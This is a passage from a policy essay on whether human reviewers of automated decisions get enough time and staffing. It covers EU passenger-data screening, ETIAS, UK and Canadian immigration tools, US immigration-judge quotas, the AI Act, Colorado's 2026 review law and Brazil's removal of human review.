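A Belgian human rights group argued that the directive violated the rights to privacy and data protection. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive in *Ligue des droits humains* (CJEU, 2022), but only by reading it narrowly and giving the human reviewers a large role.

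The Court took Commission figures for 2018 and 2019 to mean that at least five in six of the people the software identified were false matches. It still considered the system suitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime, because the software had found some real suspects. But given the number of errors, it held that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check. If a Passenger Information Unit approved matches without properly checking them, the main justification for the system would be in doubt, whereas a lender without real human review can still try to rely on an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR.

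The Court also said that reviewers may forward a match only if it supports a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, and must hold it back if they have reason to believe the processing produced a discriminatory result. Member states must give them clear rules and objective criteria for these judgments. Units must document each review. The police must take the reviewer's conclusion into account and, where applicable, prefer it to the software's.

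The judgment rules out self-learning software that could change its own criteria without human involvement. The Court reasoned that it might be impossible to tell why such a program had produced a match, which could make the individual review pointless. A reviewer who knows that the software flagged a roundabout route can look for an innocent explanation, such as a stopover with relatives, but she can do much less with an unexplained score.

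The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) adds that the reviewer should check whether the suspected offence has an objective link with air travel. It also says that, with some exceptions, passengers should receive enough information to challenge both the automated processing and the review.

These duties take very different amounts of time. Comparing two dates of birth takes seconds if the reviewer has both, but deciding whether an odd itinerary amounts to reasonable suspicion could take an hour of searching. Discrimination is even harder to detect in a single file, because a criterion that mostly catches travellers of one ethnic origin may look neutral in each case. Someone would have to examine many matches together to see the pattern.

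### How many matches reviewers discard

Passenger units publish more about their reviewers' decisions than most lenders do. The table gives the Commission's figures for the EU and the German government's figures from *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), its answer to questions from members of parliament.

| Passengers covered | Software matches | Forwarded after review | Share discarded |
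| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, 2018 | 0.25% of passengers | 0.04% of passengers | 84% |
| EU, 2019 | 0.59% of passengers | 0.11% of passengers | 81% |
| Germany, 2024, database matches | 207,409 | About 90,000 | 57% |
| Germany, 2025, all cases | 247,042 | 100,406 | 59% |

The 2019 figure is slightly below the Court's "at least five out of six", which is 83%. The Commission notes that some member states tell their units not to forward matches for offences outside the directive, so some of the discarded matches were probably accurate.

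Even so, these reviewers do more than approve the software's output. Passenger units reject most of the matches they see, while clerks at Polish job centres changed fewer than one computed profile in 100. This is probably partly because reviewers in passenger units see errors too often to become complacent. Approval also has different consequences. A clerk who accepted a profile could move on to the next person, but a reviewer who forwards a bad match sends police officers to meet the wrong passenger, and may hear about the mistake from them.

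The Commission found that police in some countries gave the units little feedback on what happened afterwards, citing confidentiality, data protection and ongoing investigations.

### What happened to the matches that passed

Belgium publishes some data on what happens after the review. The Belgian unit processed data on 36.3 million journeys in 2024, according to *Jaarrapport NTTC 2024*, the annual report of the Nationaal Crisiscentrum, which runs the unit. Police officers staff the unit day and night and deal with each police match within 24 hours. They forwarded 3,821 alerts to Belgian airports that year.

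Some of the alerts came from criteria for human trafficking and drug smuggling, which the police use to find people who are not in any database. Officers requested 358 airport interventions based on these alerts, and 51 checks (14%) were positive. For customs officers at the same unit, 340 of 789 checks (43%) were positive. The difference suggests that human review removes far fewer false alarms when an alert is based only on a travel pattern. A negative check doesn't prove that the reviewer made a mistake, since a reasonable suspicion can be wrong.

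The German government has no analysis of the results for most of the cases forwarded in 2025, namely the 76,204 that concerned objects the police were looking for. Police found the right passenger and took action in 12,819 cases involving wanted people, which is about half of the remaining 24,000 cases if the two counts are comparable. Some of the other passengers may have booked a flight but never boarded it.

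None of these results show how often a reviewer discards a genuine match. A unit could measure this by including known genuine matches among the cases, or by having a second reviewer check a sample of the discarded cases.

### An estimate of the time per match

The German government says that its unit reviews every match and that all 100 of its posts are filled. It doesn't report how many of the unit's staff review matches or how long a review takes, so reviewer throughput can only be inferred.

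If all 100 staff only reviewed matches, each would handle about 2,470 cases a year. At 120 productive hours a month, they would have 35 minutes per case. The real figure must be lower, because the posts are likely to include managers and the unit also received 7,120 requests to search its stored data in 2025. If half the staff reviewed matches, they would have about 17 minutes per case. Either is enough time to compare names, dates and document numbers properly, and far longer than the four seconds a New Jersey lawyer spent on a debt claim. It may still be too short for some of the 4,615 cases that came from travel patterns.

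A daily average also understates the workload at busy times. The German unit handles nearly 680 cases a day, and each review is useful only if the reviewer finishes it before the passenger leaves the airport. If a storm or a holiday weekend bunches arrivals together, reviewers can't postpone the extra cases to a quieter day.

Pi-NL's *Jaarrapportage Functionaris Gegevensbescherming Passagiersinformatie-eenheid Nederland 2025* (2026), a report by the Dutch unit's data protection officer, found that staff carried out the required human check and that the software enforced it automatically. Software can hold a match until someone confirms it, but it can't ensure that the person reads the file. The unit made 8,114 disclosures based on matches with the EU's shared police database and 2,282 based on risk criteria. The report doesn't give the number of matches before review, so the Dutch override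 rate is unknown.

The workload may change over the next few years. New EU rules will require airlines to collect passport data on many more flights and send it through a central router, which should start operating in 2029, according to the Dutch report. More data could produce more matches, but verified dates of birth would let reviewers rule out someone like the nurse in seconds. The Commission is also evaluating the PNR Directive. The responsible minister wrote in a 2026 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that the results were still pending.

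### ETIAS: software approves and people refuse

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System, or ETIAS, will screen travellers who don't need a visa, such as British and American tourists. Software will compare each application with police and migration databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If the software finds no match, it will approve the application without anyone reading it.

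A match starts a two-stage human process under the 2018 regulation that created the system. Staff at a central unit run by Frontex, the EU's border agency, have up to 12 hours to check whether the match concerns the applicant. If it does, or if they are unsure, the application goes to the responsible country's national unit for manual processing. The regulation forbids national units from deciding automatically based on a risk indicator and requires them to assess each case individually. Travellers who are refused can appeal.

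ETIAS applicants should normally get an answer within 96 hours. It can take up to two weeks if the unit asks for more documents, and up to 30 days if it calls the applicant to an interview. Unlike the passenger units, ETIAS reviewers can get more time for a difficult case by asking for more information.

When the Commission proposed ETIAS in 2016, it expected software to approve more than 95% of applications. If ETIAS received 30 million applications a year and 5% needed manual processing at 20 minutes each, those 1.5 million cases would take 500,000 hours, or the work of about 350 people with 120 productive hours a month. If 10% needed manual processing, the national units would need about 700 people, so a small error in forecasting the software's match rate would cause a large error in the staffing plan.

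National units may also have to do work that the original forecast didn't include. The Nationaal Crisiscentrum describes a separate EU system that compares identities across databases and creates a "yellow link" when two records only partly agree. A person, in some cases a member of an ETIAS unit, has to decide whether each link reflects two different people, a harmless discrepancy or a false identity. In 2024, Belgium analysed how this would affect its unit's organisation and technical needs.

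Nobody can yet test these estimates against real applications because ETIAS has not launched. The launch has been delayed repeatedly, and Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported an indefinite delay in August. Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, attributes the latest delay to the Entry/Exit System, which records when non-EU visitors cross the EU's external borders. By mid-October ETIAS still had no launch date, and Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, considered a 2026 start unlikely.

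### The UK's one-click acceptance

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which draws on the records of people who may have to leave the country and recommends what an official should do next. The campaign group Privacy International obtained redacted training manuals through freedom of information requests, and The Guardian reported on them in November 2024.

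According to that report, an official who accepts a recommendation clicks one button and confirms that she has updated the case on other systems, but doesn't have to explain why she agrees. If she rejects it, she has to tick boxes for her reasons and write an explanation.

The Home Office describes IPIC as a rules-based tool for managing work, and says an official reviews every recommendation and makes an individual decision. The tool recommends steps in a case and doesn't order anyone's removal. Written reasons for rejecting recommendations also have a legitimate use, because developers can learn from them where the rules produce bad recommendations.

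But only rejections require the extra work, and in the experiment with greenhouse gas figures this seemed to deter justified rejections as well as careless ones. Suppose an official has 100 recommendations to review and a rejection takes three minutes longer than an acceptance. Rejecting ten adds half an hour to her work, which she has to take from the other cases or from her break.

The published account of the manuals doesn't show whether officials behave this way. Finding out would require the number of recommendations each official handles, the share they reject and the results of a blind second review.

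### Chinook and the officer's decision

Since 2018, Canada's immigration department has used Chinook, a tool built on Microsoft Excel, to process applications for visitor visas, study permits and work permits. Chinook arranges information from the department's main case system in a spreadsheet, so an officer can see many applications without opening each file. It can also generate standard wording for the notes that explain a refusal.

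The department says that Chinook contains no artificial intelligence or decision-making algorithm, and that an officer decides every application. That may describe the software accurately, but the concern for applicants is what the officer reads. For example, a spreadsheet row may show a student's age and course but leave out her letter's explanation of why she wants to study in Canada at the age of 40. The officer can still open the letter in the main system, but whether they do will depend partly on how many applications are waiting.

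Officers' processing rates would help answer that question, but there is no confirmed figure comparable to those for American debt lawyers or benefit judges. As a hypothetical example, an officer who decided 100 applications in a seven-and-a-half-hour day would average four and a half minutes on each. A returning tourist with several earlier visas may need only two minutes, while a business plan attached to a work permit application may need an hour.

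Chinook is separate from the software that the department uses to sort some visitor visa applications. That software can approve the eligibility part of a routine application, but an officer still checks whether the person is admissible to Canada. The software can't refuse anyone, so people handle every refusal, as with ETIAS, and their workload depends on how many applications the software leaves to them.

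The federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board introduced in 2019, governs such systems. Departments fill in a questionnaire that places each system at one of four levels according to its likely impact. At the two higher levels, people must intervene at specific points in the process, and a person must make the final decision. At the two lower levels, a system may decide without direct human involvement. The directive covers tools that make or assist administrative decisions, so a department could argue that it doesn't apply to a tool the department regards as a way of displaying information.

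### What the Federal Court asked

In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant from Iran challenged the refusal of a work permit, partly because the department had used its Chinook software. Justice Henry Brown of the Federal Court held that an officer had made the decision. He accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, but considered this irrelevant. The department says Chinook contains no artificial intelligence. Brown wrote that focusing on the software would "elevate process over substance". The court's task was to decide from the record and the reasons whether the decision was fair and reasonable.

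The Amsterdam court, by contrast, ruled against Uber because the company couldn't show what its employees had contributed. The courts differed partly because Article 22 of the GDPR makes the degree of human involvement a legal question, while Canadian judicial review generally does not.

The Canadian approach gives an applicant a remedy if the reasons for refusal ignore important evidence, whether the cause was software, haste or carelessness. She doesn't have to prove how long the officer spent on her application. But standard wording makes a rushed refusal harder to recognise. An officer who read every document and one who glanced at a spreadsheet may both write that the applicant has weak ties to her home country. A court can assess whether that sentence fits the evidence, but it can't easily tell whether anyone considered the evidence before the department sent the refusal. Most refused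 visitors will never pay for a court case.

### Quotas for US immigration judges

Immigration judges in the United States, who work for the Justice Department, decide whether people must leave the country and whether they qualify for asylum. They hear cases in person, so their experience isn't evidence about the review of machine decisions, but it is useful evidence about quotas because the department set an exact number for their work.

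From October 2018, an immigration judge needed to complete 700 cases a year and have fewer than 15% of decisions sent back by higher courts to get a satisfactory rating. There were also deadlines for particular kinds of case. A display on judges' computers used red, yellow and green to show how they were doing. The 700-case target equalled the upper end of the goal for Social Security judges, which allows just over two hours for each case.

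The department argued that the target was reasonable, since judges already completed an average of 678 cases a year. But the average is a poor guide for individual judges, because one who mostly hears uncontested cases may finish 1,000 while another with complicated asylum claims may struggle to finish 400. The judges' union objected that the quota gave judges a personal stake in how they ruled on procedural requests. For example, giving an asylum seeker two more months to find a lawyer or obtain a medical report delays the completion of a case that the judge may need for her rating.

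The limit on returned decisions was meant to protect quality, but a higher court can return a decision only if somebody appeals. People without lawyers are less likely to appeal, so a judge could rush their cases with less risk to her rating.

The backlog grew despite the quota. Researchers at Syracuse University counted fewer than 800,000 pending cases in 2018 and more than 1.4 million in 2021. New cases kept arriving and the pandemic closed many courts, so the growth doesn't show that the quota failed to speed judges up. The department suspended the targets in October 2021. It had set them through the judges' performance plans, and no statute required them, so a later administration could restore them the same way.

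## What mandates say about time and staffing

No statute set the immigration judges' target of 700 cases, and the laws that require people to review automated decisions also specify little about workload. Many of the mandates in credit, welfare, online content and immigration have no capacity clause, meaning wording in a law or rule that addresses the number of reviewers, their time or their workload. Others set only a deadline for finishing the review.

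### Five kinds of wording

One law can combine several kinds of wording, so the table sorts individual provisions.

| Kind of wording | Provisions | What it means for reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent on capacity | Human involvement before a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR; US rule on computer matches; Consumer Credit Directive; Copyright Directive; California's test for human involvement | The organisation decides how many reviewers it has and how long they take |
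| Deadline only | Human intervention on request under the GDPR; US credit-record disputes; "timely" handling of DSA complaints; reviews for platform workers | Someone must answer in time, however many cases are waiting |
| General adequacy | Platform Work Directive; PNR Directive; ETIAS regulation; more weakly, Article 26 of the AI Act | Resources must be enough, but the law gives no figure |
| Excused where review is impractical | Colorado's right to human review | A company may owe less review, or none, if review would cost too much |
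| Numerical | Article 14 of the AI Act, for remote biometric identification | Two people must confirm each match, with no minimum time |

Under Article 12 of the GDPR, a bank that receives a request for human intervention has one month to tell the applicant what it has done. It can take two more months if the requests are complex or numerous, but the article does not require it to hire anyone to handle them. The UK inherited this rule when it kept the GDPR.

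Immigration has the strongest general wording of the four fields. The PNR Directive requires member states to give their Passenger Information Units adequate resources for their tasks. The ETIAS regulation requires the national units that will handle travel authorisations to have adequate resources to do their tasks within its deadlines. Those units must also assess each case individually, so a country needs enough staff to do that on time. This is close to Naito's condition, except that the regulation lets each government decide how long a case needs.

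The nearest equivalents for online content are optional. Ofcom's codes recommend that platforms have enough resources to meet their own targets, and the EU regulation on terrorist content lists "appropriate staffing" among the measures a platform may choose.

### The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly concerns the design of high-risk systems, which include software for credit scoring, benefit eligibility and asylum applications. The company that builds such a system must let people oversee it effectively, disregard its output and stop it. A screen that automatically approved each refusal after a ten-second countdown would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. The article doesn't regulate how many screens one employee has to watch.

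Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". An overseer with three minutes per file could argue that support includes time. Her employer could reply that the same article leaves it free to organise its own resources when implementing the oversight measures. That freedom probably covers how the employer arranges the work, but not whether it provides enough people to do it, though no court has had to decide the question.

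Both articles were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed amendments that postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This doubles the labour for each match, but two people who each spend one second confirming it would still meet the required number. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate, and those are the fields most likely to use the technology.

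The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who find work through apps, such as Uber drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn it into national law. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can ask for a review of that decision, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

The directive also requires platforms to have "sufficient human resources" to oversee automated decisions and evaluate their effects. These staff must have the authority to override the software, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. However, the evaluation need only take place every two years, and the directive sets no comparable staffing standard for the employees who decide whether to close a particular driver's account.

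Even so, an adequacy clause changes what a regulator can ask for. If a law doesn't mention capacity, the regulator usually has to start from a decision that went wrong and show that nobody examined the case properly. Under the directive, the regulator could ask a platform for its monthly number of decisions and staff hours before any driver had complained, and then argue about how long a decision takes.

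### Colorado's definition of meaningful human review

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* has the most detailed wording. It became law in May 2026 and covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It replaced a 2024 law that never took effect, which would have provided human review on appeal "if technically feasible". The new law provides review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The right arises when a company has used software to "materially influence" an important decision, in a field such as lending, housing, employment or public benefits, and the result is bad for the person concerned. She can then ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration. The reviewer must:

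- have authority to approve, modify or override the decision
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in how to conduct the review
- "not default to the system output"
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations, the types of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

This definition covers authority, competence and information. It covers independence only in part, because it requires the reviewer to be independent of the software but doesn't expressly require her to be independent of her manager. It doesn't mention time, but it would still distinguish Ana, who opened every credit record, from Ben, who looked only at a summary screen, because a summary is not primary evidence.

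The statute also excludes content moderation, many fraud-prevention tools, and spreadsheets that need manual analysis and don't use machine learning. A benefits agency could argue that the statute doesn't cover a fraud flag like Michigan's. For credit, the scope grew during rulemaking. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules expressly count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services.

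### When review is commercially reasonable

The statute does not define "commercially reasonable". The state's first attempt to do so was in the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, which the department later revised. The draft listed seven factors to weigh together:

- the type of review required
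- the size of the harm
- whether the harm is reversible
- the value of looking at the primary evidence
- the company's size and capacity
- the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review
- the availability of qualified reviewers.

The draft required the company to prove with specific evidence that a review was not commercially reasonable. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, such as housing, the draft presumed that review was reasonable unless it was technically or financially impossible or could not change the result. The headline of Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's report on the adopted rules refers to a "commercial reasonableness roadmap", so the final rules evidently kept some guidance of this kind, though the factors may have changed.

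Two of the seven are capacity clauses that favour the employer. A lender chooses how many reviewers to train, so it can train none and then cite the lack of qualified reviewers as a reason not to offer reviews. The burden of proof limits this tactic, because the lender would have to explain why it couldn't hire any. Small companies have a better claim. Zweifel-Keegan points out that Colorado's law, unlike California's, has no size threshold and also applies to nonprofits, so a landlord with a dozen flats may have nobody who could independently review the decision.

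The excuse should rarely work for a large lender. The lender with 20,000 refusals a month needs only two reviewers for its 600 requests. If a reviewer's time costs $45 an hour, each 20-minute review costs $15. If a proper review instead required an interview and five hours of work, the lender would need 25 reviewers and its objection would be more serious.

The draft also allowed quick reviews. In one of its examples, a shopper applies for a store's credit card at the checkout and the software refuses her. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that her credit score was below the threshold and confirms the refusal without looking at the underlying evidence, which might take two minutes. But software can work as designed and still rely on an incorrect record, as happened with George Saenz's settled debt, and the statute requires the reviewer to consider relevant primary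 evidence. If her record were wrong, the shopper would have to find the mistake herself, using her separate right to see and correct her data, and then ask for the decision to be reconsidered.

Another passage in the draft treated a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful. By that measure, 40 of Emil's reviews would count as meaningful, even though he picked the 4% of refusals he reversed at random.

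### Time as evidence about the first decision

The adopted rules mention reviewers' time, but for a different question, which is whether the software influenced the original decision at all. If it didn't, the law's notice requirements and right to review do not apply.

Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiting newsletter, quotes the relevant provisions. If an employer looks at a tool's score or recommendation for a job candidate before or during the decision, the rules presume that the score materially influenced the result. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial information other than the score, had the authority and expertise to do so, and "had the time reasonably necessary" for it.

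In the rules' example, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their scores. The presumption applies, but she can probably rebut it if the employer has evidence of her review. She can't rebut it if she just picks the top name on the ranked list.

The time requirement is therefore a condition employers must meet to avoid the law's obligations. An employer whose recruiters each review 200 candidates in an eight-hour day, or one every 2.4 minutes, doesn't break any rule by setting that pace. But it can't successfully argue that its software was unimportant, so it must send rejected candidates the notices and offer them a review. An employer that gives recruiters half an hour per candidate may not have to do either. This gives employers a real incentive to provide time, but it also means that a candidate rejected after a careful first review has no right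 under this law to a second.

The test is still unusually practical. An employer can't meet it with a job description, because the employer needs to know how many candidates each recruiter handled and in how many hours. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, remembers people asking recruiters how fast they had decided on a candidate, but never asking them to show how they had decided.

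The list of evidence an employer may use includes a decision that went against the software's output. If managers start asking for a few such decisions to put on file, recruiters will have a reason to disagree with the software even when it is right.

### Deadlines and the ban on AI assistance

Neither the statute nor the August draft set a minimum time, a workload cap or a staffing level for the later review, which the rejected person requests. The adopted provisions that Staney describes add only deadlines. The company must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45.

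If a lender refuses a man's loan application on 1 March, it has until 31 March to send him an explanation. If he requests a review on 31 March, the lender must confirm his request by 10 April and finish the review by 15 May, 75 days after the refusal. The August draft would have suspended the original decision during the review where possible. Suspending the refusal wouldn't give him the loan, but a suspension could help a tenant whose landlord won't renew her lease.

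Forty-five days is long enough to catch up after a busy week but not to make up for a permanent shortage of staff. If the lender that receives 200 hours of review work a month has one reviewer working 120 hours a month, the backlog grows by 80 hours a month. After about ten weeks, new requests would wait more than 45 days. The lender would then have to hire someone, tell the reviewer to hurry, or argue that some reviews were not commercially reasonable.

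The August draft set no time standard for reviews, but it did require records that would expose the most hurried ones. Companies had to keep timestamps, the evidence available to the reviewer, and a written justification for the result. A record of a four-second review would be as damaging to a lender as it was to the law firm that sued Daniel Bock, because a challenger could argue that nobody can consider primary evidence in four seconds. The reviewer also had to be free from steering by senior managers and, where feasible, could not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate.

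Staney also reports that AI "may not assist" in the review. The argument for the ban is that someone who reviews one program's answer with another program's help may defer to both, a form of automation bias. But the tool tested on default judgments made reviewers faster and more accurate. The same time saving on 200 hours of requests would free 52 hours a month, which the lender could use for the difficult cases.

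The ban's reach depends on its wording. The August draft barred "ADMT", the statute's abbreviation for automated decision-making technology. The statute's definition excludes some tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate or present information for human review. The draft might therefore have allowed a program that put an applicant's payslips in date order, but it would not have allowed one that recommended an answer.

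### Enforcement and xAI's lawsuit

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026, but they were not yet final when Staney wrote on 3 December. The statute takes effect on 1 January 2027 whether or not the rules are final, but a court order currently prevents the state from enforcing it.

The order comes from a lawsuit against the earlier law. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department intervened some weeks later, according to AI CERTs. Tech Jack Solutions reports that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed on 27 April to suspend enforcement. The legislature replaced the law the following month, but *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) describes enforcement of the new law as suspended too. According to Staney, the suspension lasts until two weeks after the judge rules.

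When the hold ends, only the attorney general will be able to enforce the law, because it gives individuals no new right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must first send a notice of violation if the problem seems curable, and the company then has 60 days to fix it. The attorney general doesn't have to offer this grace period for knowing or repeated violations. A lender caught rushing one review could presumably cure the violation by redoing that applicant's review, without reducing the reviewer's workload.

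The legislature made one precise staffing estimate. It gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. If a full-time employee has 120 productive hours a month, that is 48 hours a month to oversee every lender, landlord, employer and other organisation the law covers.

### The dispute over cost

Business groups objected to how much the law covers and how soon they must comply. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) argued in July that the law applies to far more software than California's rules do, and warned of disruption to routine commercial and employment operations. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that at the public hearing on 26 October, groups from technology, banking and other industries complained of conflicts with existing laws and too little time to comply.

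Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, responded to a revised draft of 6 October on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation. The draft presumed that a tool's output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and reached a result consistent with it. Crenshaw objected that a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as an accurate tool would trigger the presumption, and that this reduces the incentive to have a reviewer at all.

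Crenshaw is right that agreement proves little, as Ana's 99% showed. But a presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the employer holds the records. Under the adopted wording that Staney quotes, it is enough for the employer to have looked at the score, so the Chamber seems to have lost on this point.

Crenshaw's account of the statute is less convincing. According to the Chamber's comments, the law requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override a decision, and the draft rules went beyond that. But the statute also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the software. Those two duties take up most of a reviewer's time, so omitting them makes the rules look more demanding than the law they implement.

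The Chamber also complained that the department had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. It asked for one, along with a delay of at least 12 months or staged deadlines. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the official rulemaking page, stated that anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the proposed rules' publication. Without such an analysis, neither side had an official estimate of how many people would ask for a review or how long each review would take.

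Consumer advocates, in contrast, wanted stronger rules. EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in filing comments that called for them, and one of EPIC's lawyers testified at the hearing. The advocates have a good answer on cost, since the statute already excuses reviews that are not commercially reasonable, and a company can't fairly count the expense of reviews it would never have to conduct. Businesses would reply that proving that a review isn't commercially reasonable also costs money, particularly for a small firm that has to document its reasons case by case.

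### Brazil's removal of the human reviewer

Brazil settled a similar dispute by removing the requirement for a human reviewer. Its data protection law of August 2018 originally let people ask for a natural person to review decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2018, before the law took effect, President Michel Temer removed the words "by a natural person" through a provisional measure.

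Congress tried to restore human review in 2019, in a more flexible form. The national data protection authority would have written detailed rules that took into account each organisation's nature and size or the volume of its data processing. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the provision that July, and Congress did not override him. Brazilians can still ask for a review, but the law allows software to conduct it.

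According to the official reasons for the veto, requiring human review of every such decision would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups. It would also interfere with lenders' credit-risk analysis and reduce the supply of consumer credit, which would affect inflation and monetary policy.

These reasons would be stronger objections to a rule requiring review before a decision takes effect. The Brazilian right applied only on request, so the lender with 20,000 refusals would need two reviewers instead of 34. The vetoed text also let the authority adjust the requirement for small companies, which addresses much of the concern about start-ups. The forecast would be more plausible if requests became very common, for instance because claims companies filed them in bulk.

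What a borrower loses depends on the kind of mistake. If the lender corrects her income figure and runs the software again, she may get the loan without anyone reading her file. But if the software can't account for six months of parental leave, running it again will produce another refusal.

### What EU guidance says about sufficient time

European guidance supports the view that reviewers need enough time, but it is vague and has little legal force. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines call for a thorough assessment but do not specify how long it should take. The EDPB endorsed them in 2018, but they are not binding on courts or banks. The AI Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on Article 14, but these will not be binding either, because only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

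The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight addresses time more directly, in its comparison to semi-autonomous cars. But the paper isn't a legal interpretation, and a bank in Madrid or Warsaw answers to its national regulator, not the EDPS. The EDPS can issue binding orders to EU institutions and agencies, including Frontex. Once ETIAS starts, the EDPS could investigate whether Frontex has enough people to check matches properly within the 12-hour limit.

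## Should the law set reviewers' workloads?

None of the lenders, benefit agencies and platforms described so far has to obey a statutory limit on how many automated decisions one employee may review. A legislature could create such a workload cap, and the argument for doing so has four premises:

- Review protects people only if reviewers have enough time.
- Organisations left to themselves provide too little time.
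- A law can specify how much time is enough, and an inspector can check it.
- The mistakes that extra time prevents matter more than the cost and delay.

### Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that reviewers can do what the law asks of them, however much time they have. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" involvement. None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely, although Colorado has since done so.

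The survey shows what lawmakers want from reviewers. Green's claim that people can't provide it rests on other research, in which people often accepted wrong advice and overrode good advice. Police in London, for example, judged computer-generated face matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode software recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Training reduced automation bias but didn't remove it, and explanations of the software's reasoning sometimes made people trust wrong answers more.

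Green thinks the problem is the task reviewers are given. An agency usually adopts software because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. If Green is right, a workload cap would give reviewers more time but wouldn't make them able to do this. The cap could also cause harm by making a bad system look safe. After a false face match led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

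One reply is that much of this evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and a judge can't look up the answer. Some automated decisions instead depend on facts that a reviewer can check against documents. A reviewer who read George Saenz's receipt could have discovered that he had settled his $512 debt, and the law students who checked default judgments caught most of their tool's mistakes when it quoted the court file.

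Another reply is that employers can design the job better. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends making reviewers reach their own judgment before they see the software's, and asking them to give reasons whether they agree or disagree with it. It also says that overriding the software should not harm a reviewer's career. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which covers the review of AI-written software, gives a way to measure each condition for good review. To check competence, for instance, an employer would measure how many planted faults a reviewer catches without help.

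Green accepts that having reviewers decide before they see the software's answer can help, but says it is an open question how far better design can go. The evidence supports a narrower claim than either side makes, which is that people can catch errors when they can look up the correct answer, but there is much less reason to expect them to improve on a forecast. Even for errors they can check, reviewers need more time under the better design, because they can't skim the file if they have to decide the case before seeing the software's answer.

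### Approval before an agency uses the software

Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than simply removing the reviewers. This oversight would start before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, considering how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the agency plans to have people review the results, it would have to show by experiment that they can do so, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the work. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has used a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018.

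Examining policies before agencies use them could have stopped failures that a cap on workloads would not have prevented. Michigan's investigators followed a policy of averaging wages over a quarter, so more time per file would not have helped them much. Someone who examined that policy beforehand might have noticed that it would lead the agency to treat past wages as current ones.

Workload still matters under institutional oversight. If caseworkers catch most errors in an experiment where they have 20 minutes per file, the result doesn't show how many they would catch in two minutes. An approval based on that experiment should therefore lapse if the agency later doubles the caseload. This would in effect cap workloads based on what was tested. The approving body also needs enough staff and time to read the agency's evidence, or it will approve the plan without scrutiny.

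### Would organisations provide the time anyway?

Mistakes cost money, so organisations have some reason to avoid them even without a law. A lender that refuses a good borrower loses the interest she would have paid.

Cervical screening in the United States shows how weak that incentive can be. In a Pap test, a laboratory worker searches a slide of cells for signs of cancer or changes that may lead to it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests*, some laboratories charged as little as $1 a test to win doctors' more profitable orders. In some states, doctors could choose the cheapest laboratory and charge the patient more, and the patient had no practical way to find out how fast the laboratory had read her slide. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that witnesses told Congress that year of overworked, unqualified staff and inaccurate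 results that led to deaths.

Reason's *A Woman's Worry* (1993) reports that three professional societies opposed the federal law that followed, and that cytologists wanted the government only to require unaccredited laboratories to join existing accreditation programmes. This would have left the details to experts but still put outside pressure on laboratories, so by proposing it the cytologists partly conceded that some laboratories would not improve by themselves.

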